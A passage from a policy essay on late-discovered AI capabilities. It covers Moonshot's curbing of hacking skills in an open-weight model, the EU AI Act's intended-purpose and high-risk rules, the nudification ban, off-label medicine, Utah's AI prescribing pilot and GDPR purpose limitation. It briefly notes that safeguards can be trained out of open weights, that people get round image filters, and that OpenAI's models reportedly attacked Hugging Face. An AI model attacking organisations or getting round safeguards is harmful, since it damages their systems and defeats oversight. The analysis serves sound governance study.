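|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but they lowered its score by only 9.5 points. Without them, it would have scored about 57 points higher than K3. Hacking and ordinary programming overlap too much for Moonshot to separate them cleanly, because finding a mistake in order to correct it is already much of the work of exploiting it. To bring the score down to K3's level, Moonshot would probably have had to give up some of the programming skill that makes people want the model.

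Results from outside the company also suggest that the effect was modest. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for testing attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5 on these ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one.

The removals may not last, either. AISI warns that people can remove the safeguards from a model once its weights are public, and someone with enough computing power could train K3.1 Pro on the missing security material. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists building models that resist this kind of retraining as an unsolved problem.

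Moonshot also had to know which ability to look for. It could search its data for material on cyberattacks because it had already seen the model's hacking scores rise. A developer that had never thought of detecting dementia from letters wouldn't have known what to remove. Leaving out an ability in advance therefore gives little protection against dangers that are discovered late.

### Should an irreversible permission face a stricter test?

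A developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights, which is a reason to ask for more evidence first. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that users will find an ability that causes £10 million of damage a month. If a provider can block it within a month, the expected damage is £500,000. If nobody can block it and it stays useful to criminals for two years, the expected damage is £12 million. Open release would need to bring at least £11.5 million more in benefits than hosted access to offset the extra damage.

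Biobanks already take special care with irreversible steps. The Declaration of Taipei, for example, requires them to warn donors before making samples untraceable. For an AI model, a stricter test could include letting outside experts retrain it to see what abilities they can bring out, and leaving a margin for better tools that may come later. The developer could also host the model for some months before publishing the weights, so that users can find unexpected abilities while the developer can still respond. Moonshot allowed at most 12 days, whereas the attack on HAWK became known only after more than three months.

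Supporters of open release reply that open weights let a hospital adapt a model to its own needs and run it on its own computers, so that patients' letters never leave the building. They add that open weights help outsiders study how a model works, which may reveal hidden abilities sooner. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Defenders have already benefited from open weights. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

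The power to withdraw a model also has drawbacks. A provider may withdraw a model for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or it may run short of computers. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. If a model's weights are open, other companies can host it, and a hospital can keep a version it has tested for as long as it likes.

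Supporters can also challenge the calculation above, which assumes that blocking the hosted model stops the criminals. If the criminals can switch to another equally good open model, the damage continues and withholding the weights achieves very little. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than K3.1 Pro. This objection is strong when a model adds nothing to what people can already download. It is weaker for K3.1 Pro than Moonshot's test suggests, because AISI had found no earlier open model as capable on its ranges.

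Moonshot's rule allows more than this reply would justify. Baptista quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the public can't always use all of a closed model's abilities. In June, for example, it got only a restricted version of Mythos 5. About five months later, anyone with enough computers could download a model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, and Moonshot could not check who they were.

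A stricter test makes most sense for an open model that would give people a dangerous ability they can't yet get without restrictions. Keeping such a model hosted for another three months before releasing it openly would also delay defenders who lack access to the best closed models, and attackers might exploit weaknesses that those defenders could have found. The developer could reduce this risk by giving defenders early access to the hosted version, which it could still revoke.

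## Intended purpose in product and medical law

Moonshot had to decide whether to release a whole model, which people could then use for almost anything. Product law usually involves a narrower decision. A manufacturer says what its product is for, shows that it is safe enough for that use, and sells it on those terms. The European Union regulates many AI systems this way, and regulators have approved drugs by purpose for decades. In both fields, people later find uses that the manufacturer never stated.

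### How product law authorises a use

Suppose a company sells a stepladder for one person weighing up to 150 kg. It tests the ladder with that load and prints the limit on the side. The company can easily predict that some buyers will stand on the top step, even though the ladder isn't meant for that, so it has to design for this or warn people. A builder who bolts six of the ladders together and sells them as scaffolding has made a new product and has to show that it is safe.

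The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, follows much the same scheme. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the setting and circumstances of that use. A regulator determines this from the provider's instructions, advertisements, public statements and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

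The provider's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and policing. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess the risks of its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, test and document the system, and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements.

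The same general-purpose model can therefore fall under different rules in different parts of one hospital:

| Use of the model | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Summarising letters between clinics | Probably not high-risk |
| Shortlisting applicants for nursing jobs | High-risk, because Annex III includes recruitment |
| Deciding who is seen first in the emergency department | High-risk, because Annex III includes emergency triage |
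| Flagging possible dementia for a doctor | High-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment |

Even a use within a listed area can fall outside the high-risk rules if the provider shows, for example, that its system does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person who then makes the real assessment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives examples from recruitment. Software that puts CVs into a standard layout or plans interviews may stay outside the rules, while software that scores or ranks candidates will usually fall within them. A manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up 40 CVs and then asks which five people look best has moved into high-risk use with the second question, much as the hospital's doctor did when she asked about dementia.

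### When someone else changes the purpose

The builder who turns ladders into scaffolding has a counterpart in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. Under Article 25(1), a deployer or any other outsider takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
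- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone changing the software or its label. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. If Microsoft's usage policy forbids filtering job applications and someone in a company uses Copilot to screen CVs anyway, the company may have become the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry quoted in the article, calls the rule potentially a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

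CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) advises organisations to anticipate which changes will bring new obligations. This is sensible for planned changes but much less helpful for a capability discovered late, because staff can be using it before anyone has recognised it as a new purpose. An organisation that fears becoming a provider may also prefer not to know what its staff are doing, and so lose reports that could have alerted it to new capabilities.

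It makes sense to give these duties to whoever chooses the new use, because the company screening CVs knows which jobs it is filling and can see whom the software rejects, while Microsoft can't. But a provider's duties also require knowledge of how the system was built, which the company lacks. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to cooperate. Since a 2026 amendment, this expressly includes supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and giving the new provider access for testing.

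The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious provider will therefore rule out high-risk uses, and a customer who later discovers a valuable one may get little help in proving that it is safe. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including AI models, to have a written agreement on information and assistance. The customer may be able to get the documents through such an agreement, but would have to persuade a supplier that had ruled out the high-risk use to sign one.

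White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of foreseeable misuse for depending on an intention without specifying whose. The definition of intended purpose names the provider, which partly answers the criticism. But under Article 25 a deployer can become the provider, and its own intention would then presumably count. A use that was previously misuse could therefore become the intended purpose once the deployer has adopted it.

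### Why models got rules of their own

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses. This worked well for a program that marks exams or scores loan applications, since its maker knows what it is for. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025), the concept of intended purpose, which comes from product safety law, fits awkwardly with systems such as ChatGPT that have no single purpose. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act.

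The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Developers must document their general-purpose models regardless of what customers will use them for. If a model could cause large-scale harm, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's code of practice adds a duty to reassess a model when new information about it emerges.

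This second set of rules doesn't depend on anyone stating a purpose, so it is better suited to capabilities discovered after release. But the number of calculations used in training is only a rough guide to ability, and it stays the same when someone finds a better way to use the model. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without further training. Dementia flags are also too minor for the stricter duties, and if nobody has stated them as a purpose, they may fall outside the rules on systems as well.

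### Systems sold for everything

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May. Under paragraph 12, if a provider's materials present a general-purpose system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system will count as high-risk.

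A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough to prevent this. A company might advertise its assistant "for every job in your business" and show a manager using it to choose between applicants, while its terms forbid using it for recruitment. Under paragraph 12, that clause doesn't help the company, because its advertising promotes the forbidden use. The company has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

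Customers can treat whatever a usage policy doesn't forbid as allowed, so a provider has so far lost little by leaving a use out. But if the Commission's reading holds, the provider of a broadly advertised system may have to meet the high-risk requirements for marking exams, scoring loans and assessing asylum claims, unless it rules these uses out. Few companies could test one product properly for all of them, so most will probably exclude them. Customers will then have to look for specialised systems or take on the provider's duties themselves.

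DLA Piper takes the contrary view that the user defines the intended purpose of a general-purpose system, because the user decides what to do with it, and may therefore become the provider under Article 25. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this, but that paragraph 12 complicates it by creating a presumption against broadly marketed systems.

This reading is hard to accept as an account of the definition, because the definition refers to the use intended by the provider. It better describes what happens when a user departs from a purpose that the provider really did limit. Article 25 then moves the duties to the user, and paragraph 12 doesn't prevent this. The two readings conflict mainly where a provider has invited every use and a customer has put the system to one of those uses. It would be odd to free the provider from responsibility for a use it had advertised.

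*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) bases the division of duties on principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. For an undiscovered capability, these principles can assign duties to different parties. The provider controls the model and profits from its breadth, but the deployer may be the first to foresee the new use.

Foreseeability also matters under the Commission's draft, whose rule applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. In January, nobody could have foreseen that the hospital's model would detect dementia from letters. If the doctors published their trial in October, other hospitals could be expected to try it. The provider's system might then have acquired a high-risk purpose, even though the model and its advertisements had not changed. The provider could exclude the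 use in all its materials or meet the high-risk requirements, but the draft's general principles set no deadline for either.

A court might also find that the Commission has stretched the definition. A provider that never mentioned diagnosis could argue that it can't have intended a use it had never heard of. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. But *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, predicts that national authorities will start from the guidelines, so a company that disagrees will need to record good reasons.

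The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. At the start of December, its website still showed the draft. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of the questions about who becomes a provider.

### Adding a use to the list

If a new use turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can add it to Annex III without a new law. Article 7 allows this only if the systems are intended for use in an area the annex already covers and their risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of systems already listed. The Act also provides for a yearly review of the list.

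Teachers might discover that an essay-marking assistant can guess which pupils have an eating disorder. The Commission could add this use if the risk were great enough, because education is already one of the areas. If a dating site discovered the same ability in its software, the use would probably fall outside every area, and Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to cover it. The first condition also depends on what systems are intended for, so it might be difficult to add an ability that people use but no provider offers.

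According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the power to add uses to the list takes effect only on 2 December 2027. The duties for listed systems start the same day. The 2026 amendment postponed those duties by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

### A ban made after the harm

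The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic picture of them naked. The original Act banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not this one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that legislators added the ban because such systems had come into widespread use since they adopted the Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, nearly two and a half years after the Act was published. It covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of identifiable people who haven't consented, as well as child sexual abuse material.

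A ban based only on intended purpose would have been easy to evade, because the maker of a nudification app could call it a photo editor. The legislators therefore wrote two tests for providers. A provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell a system whose design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, unless the system has adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse.

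The second test deals with capability more directly than the high-risk list does, but it doesn't ban the capability itself. The legislators state that providers may keep developing systems that can generate and edit images. A model that can draw a realistic human body is useful for medical illustration, and removing that ability would probably damage many of its other abilities. For deployers, the test is their purpose. Someone who gets round a good filter to digitally undress a colleague breaks the ban, but a magazine that retouches landscapes with a poorly protected image model doesn't.

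The consent that makes an intimate image lawful must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A model who has signed a contract allowing an agency to "edit and adapt" her photographs has given something like broad consent, which would not be enough for a nude picture. A provider that sells a system for making consensual intimate images must have ways to collect the depicted person's consent reliably and to demonstrate it. EU law has kept the requirement of specific consent for a harm this personal, although biobanks found it impractical for research.

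Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Michael McNamara, who co-led Parliament's work on the amendment, welcomed the ban by saying "Now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). That description is fair for hosted systems but only partly true for open-weight image models, because providers can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The legislators recognise this and require corrections only as far as they are reasonable for the way a system was released.

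Companies also have to comply before they have full guidance. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report, says the Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent.

The ban shows that legislators can write a rule about what a system does as well as what it is for. But they could write it only because the harm was already recognised and had many victims. The test of a foreseeable outcome cannot be applied to an ability nobody has noticed.

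### Medicines outside their approved purpose

Doctors have long used medical products for purposes that regulators have not approved. In the United States, the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, which the manufacturer prints on its label. Doctors may lawfully prescribe the drug for other conditions, which is called off-label prescribing, but the manufacturer may not promote it for those uses.

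*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a national survey to estimate how American doctors prescribed 160 common drugs in 2001. About 150 million uses, or 21%, were off-label, meaning outside the drug's approved purpose. Of these, 73% had little or no scientific support. Roughly 15% of all prescribing in the sample was therefore both off-label and poorly supported. The figures are 25 years old and cover one country, so they don't show how common off-label prescribing is now or in other countries.

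Much off-label prescribing is reasonable. Companies have often not tested medicines in children or in people with rare diseases, and a doctor who kept to the label would have little to offer them. When a drug's patent has expired, its maker has little reason to pay for trials of a new use, because competitors could sell the drug for that use too. The law relies instead on the doctor, who is trained and can lose her licence. She can examine the patient, discuss the uncertainty and stop the drug if it does harm.

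The approved purpose therefore limits the seller much more than the user, though it doesn't always limit the seller. Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, had one of the highest off-label rates in the sample, at 83%. In 2004 the company behind it, Warner-Lambert, agreed to pay $430 million after the US government accused it of promoting the drug for unapproved uses. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, a provider is similarly judged by what it promotes as well as by what it puts in the small print.

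Off-label prescribing is an imperfect model for new uses of AI because it has safeguards that those uses may lack. A drug prescribed off-label has passed trials for at least one condition, so its ingredients, usual doses and common side effects are known. A general-purpose model may have passed no medical test. A doctor also chooses to prescribe off-label, whereas a chatbot can offer a diagnosis to someone who asked for something else.

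### Chatbots that give the advice of a medical device

American medical device law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions. Roughly, the software must give recommendations to a professional who can independently check the reasons for them. A program that tells a doctor what to do in an emergency is unlikely to qualify for this exclusion, because the doctor has no time to check.

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether the language models GPT-4 and Llama-3 would avoid giving the kind of advice expected from a regulated medical device. The study gave the models the FDA's criteria and then described patients who needed preventive care or emergency treatment. The models could stay within the criteria on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave specific advice that the FDA would expect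 from a regulated device. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any large language model to support clinical decisions.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Newer models also know much more medicine, so people have more reason to ask them. The legal difficulty remains, because software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells a program for advising on heart attacks needs permission, while one that sells a general assistant may not, even if both programs give the same advice. A rule based on what the programs say would treat them alike, but it would also apply to an enormous range of conversations. For example, if a user mentions chest pain while asking for help with a work email, most people would want the assistant to tell her to call an ambulance, and the rule would cover that reply.

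### Utah's permission to prescribe

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 gives AI a much narrower medical permission. Software from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The company calls the scheme the first of its kind in the United States. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for long-term conditions.

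Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A doctor's supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

A doctor can prescribe any drug in the pharmacy off-label for any condition, but Nolla's system may do only what is on the list, so a new ability gives it no new permissions. If it turned out to recognise eczema as well as acne, it could not treat the eczema unless the state widened the permission. This restriction would hold even if nobody had predicted the new ability. However, a limit on prescribing would not settle whether the system should tell a patient if it detected signs of skin cancer.

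The stages work for common mistakes but not for rare ones. If doctors find no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate they would have about a one in 20 chance of seeing none. After 500 patients without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear until the doctors were checking only a sample. This is acceptable for mild skin treatments. For stronger drugs, the state would need to require more patients at each stage or make doctors return to checking everything after a serious error.

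### The hospital under these rules

Suppose the invented hospital is in the EU and wants to offer the dementia flags to all its doctors. EU law on medical devices already applies, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, and most diagnostic software needs an outside assessment. That requirement would also make the system high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. But the provider never offered its model for diagnosis, so how these laws apply depends largely on what the provider did say about the model's purpose.

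Who has to control the risk to patients could depend on a few sentences of the provider's marketing, even though the risk is the same either way. If the provider's brochure promised help "with everything from letters to clinical insight", and its materials did not consistently rule out diagnosis, paragraph 12 suggests that the provider was selling a high-risk system from the start. If the provider had clearly excluded diagnosis in all its materials, the hospital would be changing the system's purpose and would itself become the provider under Article 25. The hospital would then have to prepare technical documents for a model it didn't build, and the company that built it would have no duty under Article 25(2) to cooperate.

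It is less clear when the hospital would have changed the purpose. One follow-up question about one letter looks more like foreseeable misuse, since doctors naturally ask about illness. A policy of checking every patient's letters would almost certainly be a new purpose. The doctors' trial on sixty letters falls between the two. The hospital would be wise to stop at the trial and take legal advice, because the Copilot example suggests that the actions of a few employees may be enough to make an organisation a provider.

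Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the new duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Discovering an ability doesn't change the design. If the provider's broad marketing had already made its model high-risk, the provider might therefore go on selling it under the old rules even after everyone had learned about the flags. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, which may matter if the hospital is public. The hospital could not safely rely on the exemption if it had itself changed the system's purpose after the deadline.

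Device law might give the hospital another option, because it lets hospitals make some devices for their own patients under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. It is uncertain whether asking a bought-in model a new question counts as making a device. A predetermined change control plan would not have helped, since nobody had foreseen the flags. Whether data-protection law allows the hospital to use the letters this way is a separate question.

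If a regulator were willing, Utah's pilot would be a better pattern to follow than off-label use. The permission could name one illness, one memory clinic and one action, such as suggesting that a specialist look at the patient's notes. Patients would consent before the search. For the first 100 flags, a specialist would examine the evidence before anyone spoke to the patient. In the doctors' trial, the model flagged nine of sixty letters. At that rate, the clinic would need to search about 670 letters to reach 100 flags.

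The clinic would have to change Utah's scheme by having the specialist also examine a random sample of the 570 or so unflagged letters and assess some of those patients. A doctor who reviews a prescription sees the system's whole decision, but a specialist who reviews only flagged letters never sees the patients the model missed. Without the sample, the clinic could report that most of its flags were right while the model was overlooking half the people with early dementia.

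## Whether a stated purpose can bind a general-purpose model

Medical device law concerns the purpose of a system. The hospital also has to consider the purpose of its letters, because data-protection law limits how an organisation may use information it collected for another purpose. Both kinds of law depend on someone stating a purpose before the use begins, which is difficult with a general-purpose model because people can ask it to do almost anything that involves text.

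### Data collected for one purpose and used for another

Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data (information about identifiable people) for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way incompatible with them. For example, a gym that collects addresses to post membership cards would struggle to justify selling the addresses to a slimming clinic.

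An organisation with a new purpose can ask people for consent. Otherwise it usually has to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Biega (2023), in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, lists the five things it must consider:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive, as health data is
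- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

A newly discovered capability can change how an organisation should assess the nature of its data, because a new way to analyse ordinary data can make it sensitive. Biega argues that an organisation should consider what someone could predict from its data as well as what the data states. A list of film ratings doesn't mention the viewer's sexual orientation, but researchers have predicted it from such lists.

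Organisations carry out this test themselves, and regulators rarely challenge them over it. In August 2023, Biega found only one case in a public database of GDPR penalties that cited the article containing the test. The organisation in that case had not done the test.

The rules are looser for research. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* for consultation. An organisation that reuses data for scientific research can presume that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, but it still needs a legal basis and proper safeguards. The work must also be genuine research. The EDPB lists six signs of this, including a methodical approach, ethical standards and results that others can check.

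Broad consent can also cover an area of research, such as cancer. If a project changes unexpectedly, the consent still covers it as long as the work stays within that area and within what participants could reasonably expect. EU law therefore lets a purpose cover studies that nobody has described yet. In one of the EDPB's examples, a group of university hospitals gathers data from a patient's treatment for five years and must then ask her again before adding new data.

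A 2025 Act added to the purposes that count as compatible under Britain's version of the GDPR. RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026) advises businesses to state their purposes more precisely and keep better records of their decisions.

Purpose limitation is meant to prevent function creep, the gradual spread of data or a system into uses beyond the one people originally accepted. A hospital might start by summarising letters, then use the summaries to list missed appointments, then predict who will miss the next one, and finally offer those patients fewer appointments. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, but few patients would have accepted the last one at the start.

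The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier think the GDPR is weak against gradual extensions of a purpose. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, they point out that a new purpose only has to be compatible with the original one, that organisations judge compatibility themselves, and that the limit weakens as data passes through several rounds of reuse. An organisation can guard against this by comparing each proposed use with the original purpose instead of with the latest extension.

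### Tying a trained model to its purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are more concerned about a gap in the GDPR, which doesn't apply to anonymous data. The weights of a trained model may count as anonymous if nobody can recover information about a person from them.

In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example, researchers at a public hospital train a model to detect depression and anxiety from voice recordings. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings and medical records to help improve diagnosis. The researchers then sell the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls from applicants. The GDPR does not restrict the sale if the weights are anonymous. The GDPR does apply when the insurer scores an applicant, but she may have to consent to get the insurance. The insurer could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank's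 sharing of anonymised data with insurers as a sign that this could happen.

They propose two rules:

- **For models:** people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected the training data.
- **For training data:** people may train a model on a dataset only if they can prove why someone originally collected it, and the training and use of the model must follow those purposes.

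The first rule would stop the insurer from using the hospital's model, and the second would stop it from training its own on the recordings. Both would protect the volunteers' trust as well as the applicants. The applicants gave the researchers nothing and agreed to nothing, but anyone with the model and a recording of their voices can estimate whether they are depressed.

To enforce the rules, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would add a system of registration:

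1. The developer checks why someone collected the training data.
2. It assesses how other people might reuse the model, including in ways it does not intend.
3. If any of those reuses is high-risk, it registers the model with a public authority, which lists it in a public database.
4. If it wants to publish the weights of a registered model, it waits for the authority's decision.

The authority could allow publication or require hosted access, under which the developer would keep the weights and serve only users whose purposes matched the model's. In a 2025 talk with the same title as their article, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) also discussed criteria for deciding when authorities should register, monitor or restrict a model's purposes.

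These rules suit the voice model, because one team collected one set of recordings for one purpose. But which uses the rules allow depends on how the team worded that purpose. Suppose a neurologist discovers that the model can detect early Parkinson's disease. She could not use it for this if the stated purpose were "psychiatric diagnosis", but she could if it were "medical care".

The rules fit a general-purpose model badly. Its training data may include recipes, court judgments, jokes and complaints, which people wrote for no common purpose. The rule for models would forbid almost every use of such a model if read strictly, and almost none if "publishing text for others to read" counted as the purpose.

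Registration could still work if developers of general-purpose models stated a purpose themselves instead of taking it from the training data. A developer would assess only the reuses it had thought of, so its assessment would not have listed the dementia flags. But once doctors had discovered them, the authority could look up in the register who had built the model and its stated purpose.

### The EU's two lists for health data

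The European Health Data Space, an EU law of 2025, governs the reuse of patients' records for purposes other than treating those patients. According to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*, its rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029. The final law, which is in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*, contains a list of permitted purposes and a list of forbidden uses:

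| Permitted purposes | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Public and occupational health | Decisions that harm people, based on their health data |
| Policymaking and regulation | Discrimination in jobs, insurance, loans and other services |
| Official statistics | Advertising and marketing |
| Teaching in health and care | Developing harmful products, such as tobacco or weapons |
| Scientific research | Anything that conflicts with ethical rules in national law |
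| Improving care | |

Only public bodies, or others working for them, may rely on the first three permitted purposes. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) gives non-binding advice to the national authorities that will issue permits. It explains that the list of permitted purposes is complete but the list of forbidden ones is not, so a use on neither list is forbidden. An AI company's usage policy, by contrast, generally allows any use it does not forbid.

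Training an AI model is not a permitted purpose in itself. Andacheh and colleagues note that earlier versions of the law treated it as one, but under the final version a developer must show that the training is part of genuine scientific research. A hospital could still use a language model to improve its workflow, because its purpose would be better care and the model would only be a tool.

The lists also come with strong controls. Researchers must state their purpose for using the data, and the authority publishes its decision. The researchers then work in a secure environment that records what they do, and can take out only non-personal data. If their purpose changes, they need permission for the new one.

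These controls may not cover a finished model. Suppose the voice researchers trained their model under a permit and took the anonymous weights away. The ban on harmful decisions covers decisions based on people's own health data obtained through a permit. An insurer that used the model on a stranger's phone call would be deciding from different data, so it is doubtful that the ban would apply. It would be better for the authority to identify the danger before issuing the permit. Andacheh and colleagues tell authorities to look out for tools that score individuals' risks, but an authority can't do that for an ability the researchers discover later.

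### An argument against purpose-bound permission

Some critics wanted to give up purpose limitation long before current general-purpose models existed. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, quote Moerel and Prins, who wrote in 2016 that the principle "will have to be abandoned" because of developments such as big data. Others argued that innovation depends on reusing data for purposes nobody foresaw when collecting it.

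Biega and Finck reply that many systems could work well with much less data, because extra data brings smaller and smaller improvements. They blame the practical difficulties mainly on weak enforcement, vague guidance and the cost of removing someone's data from a trained model. Their evidence supports collecting less data better than it supports keeping to a purpose, because a model trained on half as many documents might still be able to detect dementia.

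The case against purpose-bound permission for general-purpose models has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A purpose-bound permission must describe the permitted purposes in advance.
2. Late-discovered capabilities make possible uses that nobody has described.
3. A narrow purpose then blocks good new uses, while a wide purpose excludes almost nothing.
4. The provider often can't see the purpose behind a request.
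5. Nobody can control what people do with copied weights.
6. Therefore, purpose-bound permission can't work for general-purpose models.

### Describing uses that nobody has discovered

A permission only has to describe its purposes before the use, which may be long after the model's release. Under the health-data law, a researcher might apply in 2035 to use records that a hospital made in 2030, for a study that no one could have imagined at the time. An institution that uses AI can do the same by forbidding any undescribed use until someone has reviewed it. The list of purposes can then grow as people discover what the model can do.

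A capability discovered after release can also lead to a use that the stated purpose already covers. Permission for defensive security work, for example, would have covered the attack on HAWK. A purpose can also describe a way of working instead of a result. Permission to "test new uses on old letters with the names removed" covers a test for dementia, and would also cover a test for a disease that doctors have not yet identified.

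Bans can be even more durable if they name a decision rather than a technique. Suppose the law forbids insurers to base premiums on an applicant's mental health. The ban applies whether an insurer learns of her depression from a medical form, her voice or, with some future model, the way she types, so lawmakers don't have to predict these methods.

Legislators had to recognise the harm first, however, and the EU banned nudification apps only after the apps had spread. A list of bans also permits everything not on it, so people may use a new ability harmfully for months before legislators ban that use. A hospital can avoid this because it has a board to review new uses. It can ban a few uses outright and allow no others until the board has reviewed them.

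### Narrow purposes, wide purposes and review

An organisation can describe the same activity narrowly or broadly. Biega asks whether a film service that adds a new genre may use customers' old ratings to recommend films in it. If the service collected the ratings "to recommend films", the purpose has not changed. If it collected them to recommend dramas and comedies, recommending horror films is a new purpose. An organisation that chooses the broader wording will have fewer awkward decisions to make later, but its customers will know less about what they are agreeing to.

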